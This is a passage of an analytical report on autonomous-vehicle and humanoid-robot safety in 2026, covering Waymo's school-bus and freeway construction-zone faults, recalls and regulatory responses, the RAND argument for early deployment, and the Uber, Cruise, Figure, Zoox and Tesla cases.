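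In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's update had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Publicity may explain part of this, since schools that know about a problem are more likely to look for it and report it. But the cars still committed violations that the update should have prevented.

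Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. There are roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November, and at Austin's earlier rate Waymo would have received about 30 citations in that time. By the zero-failure rule, receiving none would support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had fallen by at least 90 per cent.

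That calculation assumes that schools and police recorded violations as carefully as before, and that the cars encountered as many buses as before. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and a company can avoid violations by routing its cars along other streets at school times. With those caveats, the most likely explanation is that the November 2025 update did not fix the problem and that something Waymo did later reduced it sharply.

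### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California, and its recall report described more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 18 May alone, seven cars passed between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*). A passenger in one of the spring incidents told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs and lights while police chased it.

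Seven cars making the same mistake on one day is typical of a fleet with shared software. The first car's mistake doesn't change how the others drive unless someone at the company intervenes.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled all 3,871 of its cars. It said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. At the time, NHTSA listed the remedy as under development and the restriction on freeway driving as a stopgap. The cars returned to freeways after a software update, starting in Phoenix on 29 July.

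On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo said its cars had not hit anything. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that crews could clear debris, and officers had to block it with their vehicles.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and passenger rides. It called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective measures. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, while continuing to test with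 trained people behind the wheel. The California order has no end date, and before it can be lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It was still in force when Land Line reported on it around 20 November.

The Burlingame incident shows that the July update did not eliminate the fault, though the update may still have helped. The cars made more than a dozen incursions in about two months in the spring, while press reports describe only one on a freeway in the 14 weeks after the cars returned. To measure any improvement, regulators would need to know how many closures the cars met and handled correctly, which Waymo has not published. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were a different kind of obstacle, so that incident may have had a different cause.

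### Floods and a school street

Another recall covered more than 3,000 cars after software faults led some of them to drive into standing water. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Flooding is difficult for a driverless car to detect because a deep puddle can look much like wet tarmac, and a laser pulse may reflect off the water or miss it altogether. In November, Land Line still listed flooding among the cars' recent problems, but it described no specific case, so it is unclear whether the repair worked.

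Waymo has not issued a recall over a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, in which one of its cars hit a girl. NHTSA (2026) noted a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which might have prompted a careful driver to slow down. If the car drove exactly as Waymo intended, the crash may reflect a decision about how cautiously a car should pass a school, rather than a defect that an update could correct. Whether that decision was right depends partly on which model of a good driver the investigators use.

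### A good average and a stubborn fault

In Waymo's statistics, the Santa Monica collision is one of a handful of pedestrian injuries, compared with 93 expected of human drivers. The school-bus violations do not appear, because nobody was hurt. A fault can therefore persist for a long time without changing the average.

If one in every 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus seriously injured a child, Austin's rate of one and a half passes a week, or 54 in a 36-week school year, would lead to one serious injury roughly every 18 years. Waymo estimates that its whole fleet has about 45 fewer serious crashes a year than human drivers would. Even if passing a bus were a hundred times as dangerous as this, the fleet's average would still look excellent.

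The fault would still matter, because it endangers children at bus stops and the law already specifies what a driver must do there.

Waymo's record in construction zones doesn't conflict with its comparison, which covers only surface streets. A 95 per cent reduction on those streets doesn't show how the cars behave at 65 mph beside a road crew. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. New problems also change the average slowly, because it includes miles driven years ago by software that Waymo has since replaced.

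### Why a repair may not hold

To make a learned model keep the car stationary while a bus's stop arm is out, developers have to collect recordings of stopped buses, label the correct behaviour and retrain the model. They cannot add the rule as a line of code. The retrained model may handle every recorded bus correctly and still drive past one that is half hidden behind a lorry at dusk. If the developers give the bus examples more weight, the car may start waiting behind parked buses.

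The developers need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the repaired car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. If the model processes small buses on special-needs routes differently, the developers need a separate sample of those buses.

In both of Waymo's explanations, one aim overrode another. The car left a school bus to avoid obstructing it, and it may have entered closed lanes to avoid some other hazard. Developers can give the neglected aim more weight, but this also changes how the car behaves in situations it used to handle correctly. A car that never crosses a line of cones could get stuck at a junction where police have used cones to mark a diversion.

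This evidence makes retraining a plausible reason why the repairs fell short, but that is an inference. Waymo has confirmed the dates of its updates and its own account of the causes, and the same violations happened again. It has not disclosed whether it retrained a model, rewrote a conventional rule or did both, and a badly chosen rule can also fail repeatedly.

At least one of the later violations also had a different cause from the one described in the recall report. On 12 January the car moved off because of the remote worker's answer, so a repair to the courtesy feature alone would not have prevented that violation.

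As part of its query, NHTSA is trying to find what caused the violations that came after the repair. If the courtesy feature caused all of them, Waymo's update was incomplete and a better one might stop them. If they had several unrelated causes, the company would have to find and repair each one, and the rarest would take the longest to appear.

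## Does the pace of development leave time for safety engineering?

A developer can retrain a driving model and send it to a whole fleet within weeks, but outside checks take much longer. Waymo finished updating its cars' school-bus software on 17 November 2025, and a year later NHTSA was still trying to determine whether the update had worked. The Insurance Institute's review of robotaxi crashes, published in July 2026, covered crashes up to the end of 2024. By the time it was published, a company that released a new model every six weeks would have released about 13 since the most recent crashes it covered.

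Standards are slower still. NHTSA has only begun work on performance standards for automated driving and hopes to develop them over the next three years, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The humanoid standard that Novanta is helping to draft also has a three-year timetable, from July 2025 to about mid-2028. Figure AI began home trials within months of that start date, and 1X and Unitree were selling humanoids by 2026. Their first customers may therefore live with a robot for about two years before the standard appears, and it will apply only to industrial robots.

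The drafting group hopes to keep up with new software by setting safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose how to achieve them. For instance, a limit on how hard a falling robot may land would apply whatever balance software the robot used. But testers would still have to repeat the fall test after every update that changed how the robot falls.

### The case for speed

Delay can also lead to deaths. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, about 108 a day. Waymo would gain from faster adoption, but their comparison with airbags is a good one. Researchers attribute 320 deaths up to 2009 to airbags inflating, while NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017.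 Engineers made airbags less dangerous after they had gone on sale, and far more people would have died if carmakers had waited for an airbag that could never hurt anyone.

*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 blog post by Schneier, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares robotaxis to a new medicine. Researchers end a trial early if a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. The neurosurgeon thinks driverless cars have reached that point.

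The best-known calculation is in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares allowing automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across 500 scenarios, early release usually saved more lives in the short term. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to over half a million more.

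RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, improve to 90 per cent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, they go on sale in 2040, already 90 per cent safer, and save 580,000. No such car was on sale in 2020, so the figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

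Users of the model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) specify how quickly people adopt self-driving cars and how quickly the cars improve. They also specify the cars' initial safety, the growth in traffic and whether older cars can receive upgrades. Kalra and Groves stress that the model does not predict the rates of adoption or improvement. They expect cars to improve faster when more of them are on the road, because developers learn from the miles the cars drive.

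### A worked example

The importance of these assumptions is easier to see in a smaller model. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year in a country, and automated cars prevent

40,000 × share of miles driven × reduction in the death rate

deaths a year. The country allows the cars early. For five years they drive 5 per cent of all miles and are 10 per cent safer than people, which prevents 200 deaths a year. For the next five they drive 15 per cent of miles and are 50 per cent safer, preventing 3,000 a year. For the last five they drive 30 per cent and are 90 per cent safer, preventing 10,800 a year. The total over 15 years is 70,000.

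A stricter country waits ten years for cars that are 90 per cent safer. Its drivers start buying them later, so these cars account for only 10 per cent of the miles driven in the last five years.

| Policy and outcome | Deaths prevented in 15 years |
|---|---|
| Early release, and the cars improve as planned | 70,000 |
| Early release, but for five years the cars are 20 per cent more dangerous than people | 67,000 |
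| Early release, but the cars never become more than 10 per cent safer | 10,000 |
| Early release, but a scandal takes the cars off the road after five years | 1,000 |
| Waiting ten years | 18,000 |

Early release saves 52,000 more lives if all goes well, but the early cars account for only 1,000 of those. Most of the advantage comes in the last five years, when the cars are equally safe in both countries but the early-release country has three times as many. The total therefore depends little on how safe the cars are at first, and mainly on whether they keep improving and people keep using them.

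### Replies to the argument

A regulator who wanted to follow the 10 per cent policy would have no way to check before release whether a car met it. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock showed that even a 20 per cent improvement takes billions of miles of driving to demonstrate. RAND accepts that there is no agreed method for telling when a car has reached a safety threshold.

Waymo now has strong evidence of fewer injuries on city streets, so the objection is weaker for Waymo than for any rival. It still applies when the company does something new. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, Koopman warned that miles at low speed do not necessarily predict what happens at high speed. Waymo's engineers had studied the hazards of freeways, including construction work. One of their directors said they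 had made sure the cars could handle them all, but within six months the cars were driving into closed lanes.

The second reply is that some of the people harmed would never have agreed to take part. In the example, cars that are 20 per cent more dangerous than human drivers would kill an extra 2,000 people in five years, including some pedestrians. Koopman and Widen want companies to limit this kind of shift in risk.

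Schneier also quotes one of the writers of a forthcoming book on automated driving, who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial that had caused as many deaths as self-driving tests have. That is too simple, because regulators consider whether more patients die with the drug than without it. But a drug trial has consenting volunteers, a comparison group and an independent board that can end it, and a robotaxi service usually lacks all of these. The neurosurgeon's comparison therefore works against him as well, since researchers can end a trial early for success only because someone independent is tracking the results.

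Kalra raises the third reply herself. She told RAND that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, and that the right policy probably lies somewhere between the two extremes. As a rough guide, starting the early programme in the example a year later would lead to 10,800 more deaths over the 15 years, while a scandal in year five would lead to 69,000 more. An extra year of safety work that removed the risk of such a scandal would therefore be worthwhile if that risk was above about 16 per cent. Nobody knows the real risk, and most safety work delays a product by much less than a year.

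Some critics deny that automated cars are the only way to reduce road deaths. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that claims about lives saved have crowded out discussion of other ways to make roads safer. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, also thinks there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. A city can lower a speed limit this year, for example, without retraining a driving model. But it can also allow robotaxis, so this objection weakens the claim that automated cars are the only option more than it weakens the case for the cars themselves.

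The case for speed is much weaker for household humanoids. A robotaxi replaces a driver who might kill someone, but folding laundry injures hardly anyone, so an owner who waits for a better laundry-folding robot loses only some free time. A care robot would be an exception if it prevented enough falls among elderly people to outweigh the risk of it falling on them, but no maker has yet shown that.

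### Uber, Cruise and Figure

Before the Tempe crash, Uber switched to one-person test crews, which let the same number of employees take out twice as many cars. That decision, the one-second delay before emergency braking and the disabling of the Volvo's own braking system all made testing cheaper or smoother, and each removed a safeguard. These decisions do not prove that managers knowingly risked lives to meet a deadline, and Uber had a technical reason for disabling Volvo's system. But Uber solved that problem after the crash by changing a radar frequency, which it could have done before the crash.

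The crash delayed Uber far longer than the safeguards would have. Within days, Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test, and in December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the law firm Cruise hired, its staff had tried to show officials a video of the whole crash over a poor connection, but had not told them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the crash may not have been the only cause. But losing its permits for a year would have made it harder for Cruise to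 keep up with competitors.

Baron reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are transparent about safety. Nobody has tested whether society would accept such a death, but Cruise's experience supports her view that transparency matters. Its car had not killed anyone, and much of the damage to the company came from its failure to disclose what had happened.

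The dispute at Figure AI began before any publicly reported injury. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints". He says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he also claims Figure dismissed several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

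Investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit, 15 times its value in early 2024 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). Gruendel alleges that the company cut back a safety plan while seeking their investment, and that a malfunctioning robot gouged a steel refrigerator door a quarter of an inch deep, according to AllMind AI. Figure denies the claims, says it dismissed him for poor performance and intends to contest the case. No judgment or settlement appears to have been reported since.

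The lawsuit is weak evidence of how dangerous the robots are, because it contains only one side's account of a dismissal. Records of impact tests and the refrigerator incident would be much stronger, and a trial might make them public. The case does show a gap in incident reporting. A robotaxi operator in the United States must now report a crash to NHTSA, but no similar rule requires a humanoid maker to report a malfunction like the refrigerator incident.

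### Two companies without steering wheels

Zoox, which Amazon owns, and Tesla have each built a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, although several federal standards assume a human driver.

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption by certifying in July 2022 that its vehicle met every standard. NHTSA investigated and in December 2024 reported several apparent violations, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). In August 2025 the agency allowed demonstration rides if Zoox withdrew its claims of compliance, but did not let the company charge for them. NHTSA granted the commercial exemption on 30 July 2026, four years after Zoox certified the vehicle. It covers parts of eight standards, such as those for brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers, and lasts until 31 July 2028 (NHTSA).

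Tesla began charging for rides in its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. It had not applied for an exemption from federal safety standards, and had told NHTSA that the car complied with all those that applied. On the day paid rides began, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which covers about 1,000 vehicles. The agency will examine how far Tesla's certification relied on the company's decision that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver.

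| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Route to paid rides | Exemption, four years after certifying itself | Certified itself and launched |
| Limit on numbers | 2,500 vehicles a year | None, according to Tesla |
| Special federal conditions | Monthly reports, trained remote staff, no driving in bad weather | None |
| Position in November 2026 | Exempt until July 2028 | Under audit, with no finding yet |

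One federal standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had certified its Cybercabs with temporary controls and then removed them. Tesla met the 30 October deadline but asked the agency to keep the whole response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answers to 21 questions contains no information. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told reporters he could see no reasonable reading of the standards under which the car complies. Koopman expects that the dispute could take years to resolve while the cars keep driving, according to IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*.

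Neither procedure directly tests how well the car drives. Axios reports that NHTSA, in its decision on Zoox, pointed out that it has no performance requirements for a system that replaces the driver. The agency could evaluate whether the vehicle stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but not whether it stops when it needs to, such as when a child is in its path.

The exemption still gave NHTSA influence over the driving, because the agency could attach conditions to it. Zoox must report lane departures and traffic citations every month, and NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. The agency has no such agreement with Tesla. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards on driver controls, and it expects that companies may then no longer need individual exemptions. If it finishes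 before it has performance standards for driving, it will give up these conditions with nothing similar to replace them.

### Releasing in stages, with a rule for stopping

NHTSA's exemption for Zoox starts with a narrow permission that the agency can widen as the technology matures. Waymo also expanded in stages, moving down the peninsula south of San Francisco from August 2024 and reaching San Jose and the freeways in November 2025.

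Stages help only if bad results in one stop the next, and a company can decide what counts as bad much more easily before money depends on the answer. Human drivers in the Insurance Institute's study had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. Suppose a company promises to stop if a new fleet has eight or more in its first million miles. If crashes are independent, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of being stopped. The chance would be 91 per cent for a fleet three times as dangerous, but only 55 per cent for one twice as dangerous.

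A rule based on crashes would also have missed Waymo's school-bus and construction faults, which caused no injuries. For those, a company needs a second kind of rule, such as pausing service near schools after two illegal passes of a school bus. California's order of November 2026, which covered only freeways, shows that a partial stop is practical. But the state issued it only after another set of incidents, and officials had not announced beforehand what would trigger it.

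### Testing a new model in the background

In shadow testing, a new model runs on cars that the current model or a person is driving. It receives the car's sensor data and proposes actions, but cannot carry them out. Engineers then look at where its proposals differ from what the car did.

Shadow testing can be very fast. If each of 3,000 robotaxis met a stopped school bus once every five school days, a new model would face 600 buses a day and 3,000 within a week. If it never proposed to drive past one, its developers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it would propose to do so in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. The method works well for decisions to wait or go, because a mistake is visible at once. It is much worse at showing whether a new model would merge smoothly, since other drivers are reacting to the car's actual movements. Companies have published little about how well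 shadow results predict the same model's record once it is driving, so the case for the method's safety value rests mostly on this reasoning.

### Outside review and compulsory mileage reports

The Zoox case is evidence that outside review finds problems a company misses. NHTSA's inspection found several apparent violations in a vehicle that Zoox had certified as fully compliant, but the findings came 29 months after the certification. Review would fit fast development better if reviewers worked alongside the engineers and examined each change as it was made, though they would need enough independence to reject one.

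Compulsory mileage reporting would not slow any developer down, and the Cybercab's first crashes show its value. Federal data released on 16 November listed eight crashes, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. Four involved driverless cars at under 5 mph and injured nobody. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, one of them at 53 mph, and Tesla withheld its descriptions of what happened.

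Texas had 45 Cybercabs registered at the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). If each car drove 100 miles a day for 60 days, they would cover 270,000 miles in total, and four crashes would mean about 15 per million miles. If Tesla had been running all 1,000 cars in the audit at the same daily mileage, the rate would be below one per million. Nobody outside the company can tell which rate is closer to the truth without the actual mileage, which Scanlon and colleagues also want developers to release. Their employer would benefit from the comparison, but that does not make the request unreasonable.

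### Changing the model without changing the monitor

A separately assured monitor would ease the conflict most directly. Engineers could spend a year on the monitor and fallback controller while retraining the driving model every month. The evidence so far comes from mathematical arguments and from simulations in which monitors stopped cars from hitting obstacles the model had missed. Waymo's validation layer may be an example on the road, but the company has not published how often it catches a dangerous path. Waymo's construction-zone incidents also suggest that a monitor may check the wrong things. It then needs updating, and each update restarts the slow part of the work.

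### Does safety work ever make a company faster?

Waymo is the best evidence that the pace of development can leave time for safety engineering. It began in 2009, kept people behind the wheel for years, and now operates in 14 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times, while Uber and Cruise have left the business. David Canepa, a county supervisor near San Francisco who used to oppose Waymo, told Baron that he became a fan because its cars had caused no problems in his county, though he was still wary of them on freeways. A good record can therefore win permission to expand. But Alphabet's money paid for Waymo's slow development, and a smaller company might have run out of cash before its record was long enough to help.

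Axios reports that Waymo wants regulators to adopt certain standards. These could reward safety work, but they could simply keep new competitors out if a newcomer with good evidence would still need 15 years of driving to meet them.

The Cybercab audit will influence which approach other companies choose. Tesla reached paying customers without the conditions that Zoox accepted, and it aims to deliver the first cars to buyers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading of the standards, the next company will have little reason to apply for an exemption and submit monthly reports. If NHTSA rejects it, Tesla may have to take its cars off the road, and Zoox's four-year route will look quicker than Tesla's.
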